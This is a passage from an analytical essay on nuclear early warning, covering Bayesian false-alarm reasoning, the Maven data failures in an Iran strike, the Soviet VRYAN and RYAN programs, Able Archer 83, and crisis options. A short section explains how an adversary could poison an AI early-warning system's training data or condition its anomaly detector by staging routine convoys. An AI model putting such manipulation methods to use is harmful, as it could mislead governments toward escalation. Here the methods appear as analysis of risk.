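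Even a good record of past alarms can mislead the people who set the threshold for issuing a warning. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that the public remembers failures such as Pearl Harbor, while successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government. If a warning prompts a government to prepare and the adversary then calls off the attack, the warning may look like a false alarm. An agency that counted it as one might set the threshold too high.

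### Old data and deliberate deception

The calculations above assume that the system's information is current and that nobody has tampered with it. Out-of-date information can lead to mistakes such as the American strike on the school in Minab, Iran. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that gaps in its targeting database seem to have contributed directly to the mistake.

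CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, gives more detail from Pentagon investigators. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

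Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people, while the investigators' list of causes includes overreliance on AI. The two accounts are compatible, because people relied on the software to find errors that its maker says it was not responsible for finding. Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but combining more sources did not solve the problem. It can correct an old entry only if the system has the newer evidence and something prompts a comparison. In nuclear warning, a database might still list a warhead depot that has since become an ordinary warehouse, and analysts could then mistake its delivery trucks for a nuclear convoy.

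An adversary can cause errors on purpose by using camouflage to make a system miss things. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions may well do better, but the newspaper quotes an estimate from Ukraine that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because troops still camouflage them.

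Decoys can cause false warnings. A state might scatter dummy launchers simply to protect its real ones, and McDonnell and colleagues list decoys among the ways AI could help nuclear forces survive an attack. An opponent could mistake the dummies for a real dispersal. After investigating enough of them, its analysts might also start to dismiss real launchers.

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a machine-learning system learns from. McDonnell and colleagues think poisoning an early-warning system could plausibly lead a government to escalate. An adversary might break into a database and change labels, but it could also influence an anomaly detector without hacking. If Russia drove empty warhead trucks out of a depot every month, the detector would learn to treat these trips as normal, much as Israeli analysts learned to ignore Egypt's yearly exercises before 1973.

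Fabricated media can add false evidence. In 2023 a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilization. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article, recounts the episode and warns that an AI intelligence platform could raise a false alarm of mobilization. A system that reads thousands of public sources might find hundreds of reports of such a speech. If it treated each as independent evidence, it would repeat the error of the five indicators on a much larger scale.

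Satellite images are now being faked too. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) examines fabricated pictures from the Iran war, and Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* mentions earlier ones from Ukraine and from the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. On July 30, 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that could create custom images of any place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo that its author made with the tool, next to a real silo. Google announced the next day that it was temporarily withdrawing the tool.

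According to the article, doctored public maps are unlikely to fool another country's military intelligence. That seems right for a government with its own satellites. The danger is greater for governments, companies and journalists that depend on public images. A leader could also come under pressure to respond to an image before anyone had shown it was false.

### When nothing seems to be happening

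The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of warnings as proof of safety. Bayes' rule also shows how reassuring that lack should be. In the imaginary crisis, the chance of real preparations on a given day is 1 percent. If the system catches 95 percent of them and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000, a day without an alarm is real reassurance, because it lowers the chance to about 0.05 percent.

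Now suppose the adversary is considering an attack with missiles that already sit armed in their silos, and the system would catch only 10 percent of the preparations for it. If the system raises no alarm, the chance falls only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Because the screen would look the same in both cases, a leader who does not know which attacks the system can detect could easily mistake this small drop for the larger drop in the first case.

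American naval intelligence made a mistake of this kind in 1941. After November 26, its listening stations picked up no more signals they could attribute to Japan's aircraft carriers. The Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were in home waters, and analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported no sign that the fleet had moved. But an American study that March had warned that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without warning from intelligence. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore treat radio silence as equally likely whether the carriers were in port or crossing the open Pacific, so on their view the silence was not evidence that the carriers were in port.

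Silence can also mean that the equipment has failed. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated that the two American listening stations had a 70 and a 90 percent chance of working. If neither was working, hearing nothing was no evidence about the carriers. A modern system should likewise distinguish a clear picture of an empty road from a picture obscured by cloud.

The Pearl Harbor model depends on its starting assumptions, a limitation that no amount of data about signals would remove. It initially assigns an 85.5 percent chance that the carriers' target was Manila Bay and a 9.5 percent chance that it was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. Days of silence moved the estimate toward Oahu, but far too slowly to make it the most likely target before the attack. Bayes' rule helps analysts reason consistently from their assumptions but is not a test of whether those assumptions are right.

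### How to reduce the errors

Better sensors and independent sources could reduce both false warnings and missed preparations. McDonnell and colleagues expect AI to help governments watch more places, in more detail and for longer periods, and to point out important changes to analysts. With continuous coverage, analysts would miss fewer convoys and could follow a suspicious one long enough to find out whether it was harmless.

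Better knowledge of ordinary military activity would help too. In the crisis with defensive alerts, only 4.6 percent of warnings were right. Suppose exercise schedules and years of past images let analysts explain three-quarters of the false alarms, cutting the false alarm rate from 20 percent to 5 percent. The share of warnings that were right would rise to about 16 percent. Most warnings would still be false, but analysts would have far fewer to investigate.

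An independent source could help much more. Suppose a government has an agent who would report 80 percent of real preparations and raise a false alarm on one quiet day in 100. If the satellite system and the agent both warn on the same day, the chance that they are right is about 79 percent, even with the satellite system's false alarm rate at 20 percent. But this holds only if the exercises and defensive alerts that confuse the satellite system do not also confuse the agent. If the agent is repeating rumors about the trucks in the satellite picture, the chance stays close to 4.6 percent.

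If the government required both sources to agree, it would miss 24 percent of real preparations. If it acted on a warning from either source, it would miss only about 1 percent, but it would have a false alarm on almost 21 percent of days without preparations. A sensible arrangement would let either source trigger a closer look and require both to agree before any more serious step.

Some independent checks may disappear when people most need them. During the Iran war, the satellite company Planet Labs first delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days, to keep adversaries from using them. In April 2026, it began withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). A government without its own satellites might similarly lose its best way to check an ally's warning.

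Greater accuracy could also make people careless. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, predicts that more capable AI may make fewer routine errors but mislead more convincingly when it is wrong. An accurate system does deserve more trust than an inaccurate one, but people could come to trust a system over thousands of quiet days when its warnings hardly mattered, without anyone having measured its false alarm rate in a nuclear crisis.

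## What did the Soviet computer-aided watch for nuclear attack show?

From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, ran a worldwide watch for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. The watch was called RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". To help with warning, the KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. The model was called VRYAN, with the V standing for the Russian word for "surprise".

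The model calculated national strength from a large database, while the watch relied on people, who wanted computers to help with their reports but had trouble getting them to work. The two are easy to confuse because documents and historians use both names loosely. This confusion produces a story, unsupported by the evidence, about a computer that read spies' reports and nearly started a war.

### The computer model

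Most public knowledge of VRYAN comes from the 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Censors removed many of the review's sources before its release, and the word "reportedly" appears repeatedly in the released text.

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The agency had told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without such a model. KGB analysts assumed that the Americans might attack if they ever gained decisive overall superiority, so they thought a program that measured superiority would provide strategic warning.

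The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. Economists and military experts from other parts of the government helped them, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. Reports from the model are said to have gone to the Politburo monthly.

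The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70 to leave a margin. They considered 40 critical. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

Nobody has published the formula, but an invented example shows how much such a score depends on its weights. Suppose Soviet economic output is 30 percent of American output and the Soviet missile force is 90 percent as strong as the American one. If the economy counts for 60 percent of the total and missiles for 40 percent, the Soviet score is 54. If the economy counts for 80 percent and missiles for 20 percent, the score is 42, which is almost critical, although nothing in either country has changed. American economic growth can also lower the score. With the original weights, a rise of one-quarter in American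 output would cut it from 54 to about 50, even if the Americans had built no new weapons.

The Soviet Union may have been vulnerable, as the model indicated. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that Soviet forces surviving a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But Soviet weakness was not evidence that the United States intended to exploit it. The score also could not show when an attack might come, so it was more like today's rankings of countries by risk of instability than a warning of an attack within hours or days.

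The Politburo's likely response to a score of 40 is uncertain. According to the board, the KGB and the military would have told political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A heavily censored passage also mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the censorship hides the source of this claim. The board found no sign that the military had tied its plans to the model, or that the Politburo had prepared for any particular score.

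The board admitted that it was "not clear" how far VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking. It guessed, plausibly, that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and would have respected a number that looked scientific.

### The human watch

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced RYAN at a closed meeting of senior officers in May 1981. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA's history center, describes a possible link between RYAN and a KGB forecast from earlier that year. Using a computer program, the KGB had concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. But Fischer relies on a newspaper article for this and acknowledges that the reasons for the alert are unclear.

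American military operations may have contributed to Soviet alarm. From February 1981, US aircraft flew straight toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. That summer, 83 American and allied warships crossed the North Atlantic undetected by keeping radio silence, jamming radars and sending false radar signals. The fleet sailed after Andropov's announcement, so it cannot have caused the alert, but it would have given Soviet officers good reason to worry about a surprise attack.

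KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. In February 1983 Moscow sent more urgent orders for station chiefs to organize a continual watch using their whole operational staff. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of documents and commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the 20 tasks attached to the London station's order. Officers had to watch the places where British and allied leaders would make nuclear decisions, find possible evacuation sites, check the supplies in blood banks, and monitor the heads of churches and banks.

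The list of possible indicators grew, and by October 1983 a KGB research institute had filled seven binders with them. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) grouped them under politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy. Some would have been excellent evidence, such as crews taking nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. Much weaker ones included a crowded White House parking lot, former presidents arriving in Washington, campaigns for blood donors, museums closing for repairs and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

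The usual figure of 292 indicators comes from the *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) by the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch was the KGB's most important partner in RYAN. The report counted 226 of the indicators, or 77 percent, as "covered, though to varying degree". This measures only East German coverage, and the KGB may have covered more or fewer.

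The 77 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts a cattle slaughter and the loading of a bomber equally. The Stasi acknowledged that it needed to do more to monitor Western political and military leaders, and that it could not reliably check on American strategic nuclear forces. It had also not yet decided which indicators mattered most. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and no rule for how many should trigger an alarm. The 40,000 weighted elements belonged to the other part of the program.

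Some entries made it hard for any observation to be reassuring. In 1986 the Stasi proposed adding both increases and decreases in travel between West Germany and West Berlin. Including both is defensible, because either could be a departure from routine. But the Stasi also proposed adding efforts by Western intelligence services to keep to their usual routine when events should have made them busier. An officer using this list could report unusual activity as a sign of attack and the absence of unusual activity as an attempt to hide one.

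Information from the watch reached Soviet leaders by several routes. A former KGB officer in Washington recalled that cables from RYAN went into daily briefing books for the Politburo. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division in Moscow to monitor the indicators around the clock. The division's head also served as secretary of a RYAN commission led by KGB chairman Viktor Chebrikov. The KGB set aside 300 posts for the program, 50 of them in the new division. Officers abroad sent monthly reports, and urgent ones when necessary, directly to the head of foreign intelligence.

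### Reports that their authors doubted

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called RYAN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow required its officers to report alarming signs even if they did not believe an attack was coming. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

The harm comes from headquarters in Moscow misjudging how officers decide what to report, which can happen even if nobody lies. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, and an officer under orders files an alarming report in nine peaceful months out of ten and would certainly file one if an attack were coming. Each such report should multiply the odds by only about 1.1, so reports from three officers working independently should raise the chance of an attack from about 0.01 percent to about 0.014 percent. But if headquarters thinks officers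 file such reports in only one peaceful month out of ten, it will multiply the odds by ten for each report and conclude that the chance is about 9 percent.

American deception could have made matters worse. The US review quotes the FBI admitting that some double agents had given the Soviet intelligence services material on American military plans that could suggest preparations for a preemptive attack. A KGB officer who honestly passed on such material would have given Moscow more reason to worry.

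It is hard to tell how often the circle produced false alarms. KGB and East German records confirm much of what Gordievsky revealed about the program, but they do not show how many officers sent reports they doubted. By contrast, Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, described RYAN as "window dressing" that consisted of regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. Bakatin took over in 1991, when the program was outdated, so his account and Gordievsky's could both be right about different years.

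Some people inside the program also doubted the method. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, visited East Berlin. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, recorded his remarks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Shapkin warned that the large number of Western activities, and of indicators pointing to them, could deceive the watchers. He added that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off all the indicators. He wanted to cut the list of indicators to steps that no attacker could skip. He considered even this shorter list only a substitute for documents or agents that might reveal the decision itself.

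Shapkin was also cautious about computers. After seeing the East Germans' systems, he told them that, in Soviet experience, such projects might never work unless their designers solved software and compatibility problems. Schaefer and colleagues attribute this remark to Wolf and treat it as a jibe at Soviet computing, but in the note the speaker is Shapkin. They also infer that both men feared a false warning could lead to a preemptive Soviet strike. That fear would have been sensible, but the note doesn't mention such a strike.

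According to Wolf's note, the KGB's new division would have to keep checking whether events really amounted to a crisis. He criticized the program more bluntly in his 1997 memoir, calling the Soviet "war games" a "burdensome waste of time". By then he had good reason to distance himself from the program. Earlier, his service had followed the KGB's instructions and built its own situation room, list of indicators and emergency reporting system.

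### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise held from November 7 to 11, 1983, in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was the last part of a larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge. In the fictional scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe.

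The exercise came at a bad time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States had invaded Grenada in October, and it was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles' range was 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from there. But Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometers, and the Soviets calculated that they would have only about eight minutes' warning of a strike on Moscow.

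Several things that happened during the autumn exercises match entries in the KGB's catalogue:

| Indicator in the 1984 catalogue | What happened in autumn 1983 |
|---|---|
| Large transport aircraft carry many US troops to Europe | About 16,000 troops flew to Europe under radio silence |
| Units hand out gear to protect against weapons of mass destruction | Participants put on such gear after simulated chemical attacks |
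| Staffs move to reserve command centers | Participants moved to an alternate war headquarters |
| Military communications change significantly | Staff used a new format for messages releasing nuclear weapons |
| Units receive nuclear weapons from storage | Some US aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads |

The matches show how the activity in an exercise could match indicators on a list like this one. The catalogue dates from the following year, so they are not evidence that anyone in the KGB was counting indicators that week. A careful analyst would discount the matches, since one exercise explains all of them, but the KGB gave its analysts contradictory guidance on exercises. In two entries, it told them to disregard unusual activity at NATO headquarters if it was part of a large exercise. In another, it listed extensive exercises themselves as an indicator, and in a fourth it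 warned that NATO might use an exercise as a pretext for keeping troops ready.

Gordievsky wrote that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe, reporting an alert at American bases and implying that one possible reason was the start of a countdown to a nuclear strike. There had been no such alert. Gordievsky is the only source for the telegrams, and nobody has published their text. If his account is accurate, headquarters raised the possibility of a strike with its officers before they had reported any evidence of one.

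The 1990 review adds that the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. The American officers in charge of the exercise noticed unusual Soviet activity but did not respond. The board thought they were right not to, but said they had relied on instinct because nobody had told them what such activity might mean.

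### How dangerous was 1983?

American intelligence agencies first concluded that the danger was mostly theater. In May and August 1984 they told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board strongly disagreed. It believed that some Soviet leaders had truly feared an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations "on a hair trigger". The board was also dismayed that the agencies had been so confident when they knew so little about how the Kremlin made decisions. Robert Gates, who had been in charge of analysis at the CIA, eventually came to a similar view. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Wilson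 Center's *Crying Wolf?*

Other evidence supports this. History News Network lists an article of November 19, 1983, in which the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, publicly acknowledged that it was difficult to tell a NATO exercise from an attack. His statement could have been propaganda, but a formerly secret letter of September 1984 is harder to dismiss. In it, Chebrikov wrote that the KGB's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

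Miles (2020) makes the main case against a near miss in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer. He describes it as a research and development project and finds that Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. East German records give him some support. In a note dated November 7, the day the exercise began, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, says that there had been no central decisions yet on RYAN (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Project RYaN*). The division meant to watch the indicators day and night did not exist for another eight months.

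Miles also draws on what Soviet leaders said in private. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. In May 1983, when Andropov was Soviet leader, his foreign minister told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

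Even the air alert is disputed. According to the Wilson Center, Miles found that it began and ended before Able Archer started. The corresponding part of the American review is still secret, so outsiders cannot compare the dates.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an American attack in the early 1980s, but the public evidence that they came close to launching their own in November 1983 is weak. Miles is probably right that RYAN could not have driven them to it. But calling RYAN "nowhere near operational" can mislead, because stations had been receiving RYAN instructions for two years by then. It was risky for Moscow to collect alarming reports before it had built a system for judging them.

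Later reports show less alarm. For example, the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) describes that year's Able Archer simply as a command staff exercise. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and relations with Washington had improved. A RYAN report from November 1983 would be far better evidence of what the KGB thought at the time, but nobody has released one.

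The danger of a preemptive Soviet strike depended on Soviet doctrine as well as RYAN. The doctrine held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage, and Soviet exercises regularly showed Soviet forces preempting an imminent NATO attack. Under that doctrine, a false warning would have been dangerous whether it came from a computer or a person. The American review mentions an intelligence report that many Soviet officials had discussed a desperate first strike while Andropov was in power, but it does not establish that the Politburo considered one.

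### What machine learning would change

Some of the program's faults came from its assumptions, some from the way the KGB ran it and some from the technology of the time. Machine learning would help most with the last group:

| Fault | Origin | Likely effect of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| VRYAN treated weakness as a sign that an attack was becoming likely | Assumption | Keep it |
| The watch expected visible preparations, even from forces already on alert | Assumption | Keep it |
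| The catalogue included common, harmless activities | Assumption and technology | Remove part of it |
| Officers had to report signs they doubted | Organization | Remove it for some data, hide it in other data |
| Alarming reports led to demands for more reports | Organization | Worsen it |
| The score may have looked more scientific than it was | Assumption and organization | Keep or worsen it |
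| Reporting was slow, and people entered data by hand | Technology | Remove most of it |

A modern version of this watch would have much better technology. KGB and Stasi officers often had to collect messages from hiding places or meet their agents in person, which took careful planning. Modern sensors and software would avoid much of the resulting delay and much of the data entry. The Stasi also knew that it had to learn what was normal before it could recognize unusual activity. Years of automatic counts could show which indicators, such as a crowded parking lot, were too common to deserve much weight.

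Better counting would not have corrected VRYAN's central assumption, because there had been no nuclear attack on a weakened nuclear power to test it against. Engineers could still train a model to reproduce the judgments of KGB experts, perhaps very accurately, but it would repeat their mistake. VRYAN had 40,000 explicit weights, so a skeptic could at least ask why coal production counted for so much. The same assumption would be much harder to find in a neural network with billions of internal settings.

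A machine that counts trucks has an advantage over an officer in Gordievsky's position because it has no career to protect and so would not exaggerate to please headquarters. But much of the evidence in strategic warning still comes from people. A language model's summary of the London station's reports would reflect whatever the officers had felt obliged to include, and might leave out the faint signs of reluctance that an experienced reader would notice. Developers could also recreate the old incentive to exaggerate by penalizing a system heavily for missed threats and hardly at all for false alarms.

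Software could make the demand for more reports a worse problem because it can act on that demand much faster than people can. Suppose a satellite sees a harmless convoy near a depot on 2 percent of its passes. With one pass a day, analysts will see a convoy about once every 50 days. If an early sighting prompts the system to order ten passes a day, they will see one about every five days. Traffic on the road hasn't changed, but a leader who looks only at the number of sightings will think it has increased tenfold. Analysts can easily correct for this by dividing the sightings by the number of passes, but only if they know that the system changed its schedule and remember to allow for it.

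An adversary's reaction to being watched is harder to correct for. An adversary made nervous by extra surveillance may move its launchers or tighten security at its depots. The extra convoys would then be real, and dividing the count by the number of passes would not remove them. Able Archer exposed a similar gap on the American side. The 1984 estimates had not compared American military operations with Soviet activity in any detail, so analysts could not tell how much of what they saw was a reaction to the United States. Software could make that comparison quickly, but only if the government supplied data on its own secret operations as well as the adversary's.

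## What can leaders do with hours or days of warning?

Once missiles are in flight, a president has time for little beyond deciding whether and how to retaliate. A few hours' notice before any launch is enough to order another satellite picture and call the other side. With a few days, leaders can also send envoys, work through foreign governments and move forces out of danger. Governments have tried most of these options in past crises, but it is hard to show that a warning prevented a nuclear attack, because there is seldom evidence of what the other side would have done without it.

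### The options and their costs

The times in the table are rough estimates, and several depend on whether other people cooperate.

| Option | Time needed | Can leaders reverse it? | How the adversary might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek more evidence | Hours for a satellite picture; days or weeks for an agent's answer | Yes | It may notice nothing, or think the observer is looking for targets |
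| Consult allies | Hours to days | Yes, unless someone leaks | Caution, or building support for an attack |
| Call the adversary | Minutes to hours, if it answers | No, but a second call can clarify the first | Reassurance, a threat or a bluff |
| Use intermediaries | Days to weeks | Partly | A way out of the crisis, or an attempt to isolate it |
| Publish the intelligence | Hours to days | No | An attempt to deter it, or an excuse for war |
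| Disperse forces | Hours for bombers; up to several days for submarines in port | Yes, but slowly | Self-protection, a gesture or preparation for an attack |
| Protect leaders | Minutes to hours | Yes | Fear of an attack, or preparation for one |

Seeking more evidence is usually the best first step because it takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. Satellites can collect it discreetly, but questioning an agent is riskier. In Euromaidan Press' *Former spy boss* (2025), Illia Pavlenko, a former Ukrainian intelligence chief, describes how Russian officers may identify a Western agent, leave him free and feed him documents. When his handlers send him back for details, the Russians learn from his questions that the material has reached someone who takes it seriously.

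Leaders can call the adversary within minutes if the other side is willing to answer. But India and Pakistan left their military hotline idle throughout their 2001–02 standoff, according to Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*. In 2019, after Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot, Prime Minister Imran Khan tried to speak to his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi. India's high commissioner in Islamabad later said that India had refused and offered to take any urgent message through him instead.

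Intermediaries can help when the two sides won't talk. In 2019 the United States persuaded India and Pakistan that neither was planning to deploy nuclear weapons. But American officials had earlier endorsed India's right to defend itself, which made Pakistan doubt their neutrality, and Pakistan retaliated for an Indian air strike without telling Washington first. Informal messengers are even less dependable. Perkovich (2026) recalls in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that during a crisis in 1986–87 a leader of Pakistan's nuclear program told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence were at stake. The journalist spent several weeks looking for a publication that would pay more for the interview, so the warning reached India late.

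Publishing intelligence can win over foreign governments and make a surprise attack harder. But it can also show the adversary which of its telephones are insecure, and the government that published may then lose a source it needs for later warnings.

Dispersing forces is the hardest step for the other side to interpret. To judge how serious such a move is, Perkovich suggests asking whether it is secret, hard to detect and rare, whether it involves nuclear weapons, and whether it fits an attack better than self-protection.

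France made an ambiguous move of this kind in March 2022, when President Emmanuel Macron sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to join the one already at sea. France had never had three of its four out at once. Macron did not announce the move, but he meant Russian officials to notice it. It meets three of Perkovich's five criteria for a grave move because it was unannounced, rare and nuclear. Perkovich still considers it a gesture, partly because France had made no threats and Macron was trying to mediate with Putin. Russian analysts needed that political context to reach the same conclusion.

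A high level of readiness is also expensive and dangerous to maintain. During India's conventional mobilization in 2001–02, reserve formations needed more than a month to get into position. The operation cost about $1.5 billion and resulted in 798 casualties, according to Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. Baum and colleagues point out that keeping nuclear forces on high alert may deter an attack but makes an accidental launch more likely.

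Moving leaders to safety is quick, and it is easy to reverse. But a government planning a nuclear attack would do the same, which is why KGB officers looked for such moves under RYAN.

### Launch on warning

Strategic warning does not make missiles fly more slowly, so leaders would still have only minutes to decide after a launch.

Leaders with three days of warning can use the time to review the retaliation options calmly, agree on what evidence would confirm an attack and make sure the president stays near secure communications. They might also decide in advance not to retaliate until a warhead has landed.

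They can also make it less risky to wait for proof of an attack. Suppose a country has 100 warheads on silo missiles, 20 on submarines at sea and 60 on submarines in port, and a first strike would destroy everything except the submarines at sea. A president who waits for proof will have 20 warheads left. If days of warning allow the submarines in port to sail, the president will have 80, and therefore less reason to fire the silo missiles based on a radar signal.

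The United States would gain less from this, because it always keeps submarines on patrol. Its silos may also be less vulnerable than planners once assumed. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike.

Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, called "decide under attack". The president could respond to a missile warning by ordering a delayed retaliation. Forces would carry out the order even if the president died, but the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly and then cut communications before the president could cancel the order. A government with days of warning could at least check its backup communications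 before relying on such an order.

Strategic warning can also increase the pressure to launch, because it makes a missile alarm more believable. Suppose the sensors detect every real attack and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack today is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If intelligence reports correctly put today's chance at 1 percent, the same alarm is about 99 percent likely to be real. But if the reports are mistaken and the chance is still one in a million, the alarm is only about 1 percent likely to be real, and a president who trusts the reports will be almost certain that missiles are coming.

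In September 1983, a Soviet early warning center received a false alarm of several American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol by not reporting an attack to his superiors. If they had told him that week to expect an attack, he would have had less reason to doubt the alarm.

### The American alert of October 1973

In October 1973, the Nixon administration feared that the Soviet Union would send troops to Egypt, which was losing a war with Israel. On October 24, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States would not join it in enforcing a ceasefire. Within hours, the United States moved its forces worldwide from defense condition 4 to 3, a higher state of readiness. It thus responded to warning of a conventional intervention with an alert that included some nuclear forces.

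Henry Kissinger was then secretary of state and national security adviser. In a 1985 interview that Perkovich quotes, he said the administration wanted to take steps that Soviet intelligence would detect, such as calling people back from leave and putting more bombers on alert. "We were far from a decision to go to nuclear war," he said. Perkovich notes that Kissinger was often duplicitous but finds this account fairly accurate, and closer to what Moscow understood at the time.

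Scholars still disagree about whether the 1973 alert was a nuclear threat. McGeorge Bundy, an earlier national security adviser, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts counted the alert as one of at least five American nuclear threats.

Soviet troops did not go to Egypt, but the alert may not be the reason, since Brezhnev may never have intended to send them. The alert was also risky. Kissinger meant it as a message, but a Soviet analyst would have seen people returning from leave and bombers getting ready, which could also happen before an attack.

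### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied heights above an important Indian road near Kargil. Preparations had begun before the previous winter, but India did not realize until the third week of May that hundreds of men were involved. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants.

On the night of May 26, Indian intelligence intercepted a phone call between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff in Islamabad. The call showed that the army had planned and carried out the operation. India suspected that Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, did not know the whole story. In June it sent him transcripts through a private channel run by a former Indian journalist and a former Pakistani foreign secretary, and gave copies to other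 governments. The intercept was a great success for Indian intelligence, but it came weeks after the incursion.

The evidence of nuclear preparations is much weaker. Bruce Riedel, who worked on President Clinton's National Security Council, has written that American intelligence detected signs that Pakistan planned to bring nuclear weapons into the conflict. Sood, a retired Indian diplomat, thinks the United States may have had satellite images of activity at a Pakistani missile test range and an air base. But Musharraf denied having moved any nuclear weapons, and so did India. Both had reasons to deny it either way. Activity at a missile range could also have meant a test or a deliberate show of force. Sood does not date the signs, so it is unclear how much notice Washington had.

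Sharif flew to Washington on July 3 to ask for support. Clinton refused and told him to withdraw his forces. A Pakistani minister later claimed that their meeting "had averted a wider conflict in a nuclear environment". Sood believes the intelligence strengthened Clinton's resolve to end the fighting, which is plausible. But Pakistan's army was already losing ground, China had publicly advised a return to the earlier positions, and the US Congress was considering a resolution to suspend international loans to Pakistan. Even without any nuclear warning, Clinton would probably have pressed Sharif to withdraw.

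### Ukraine, autumn 2022

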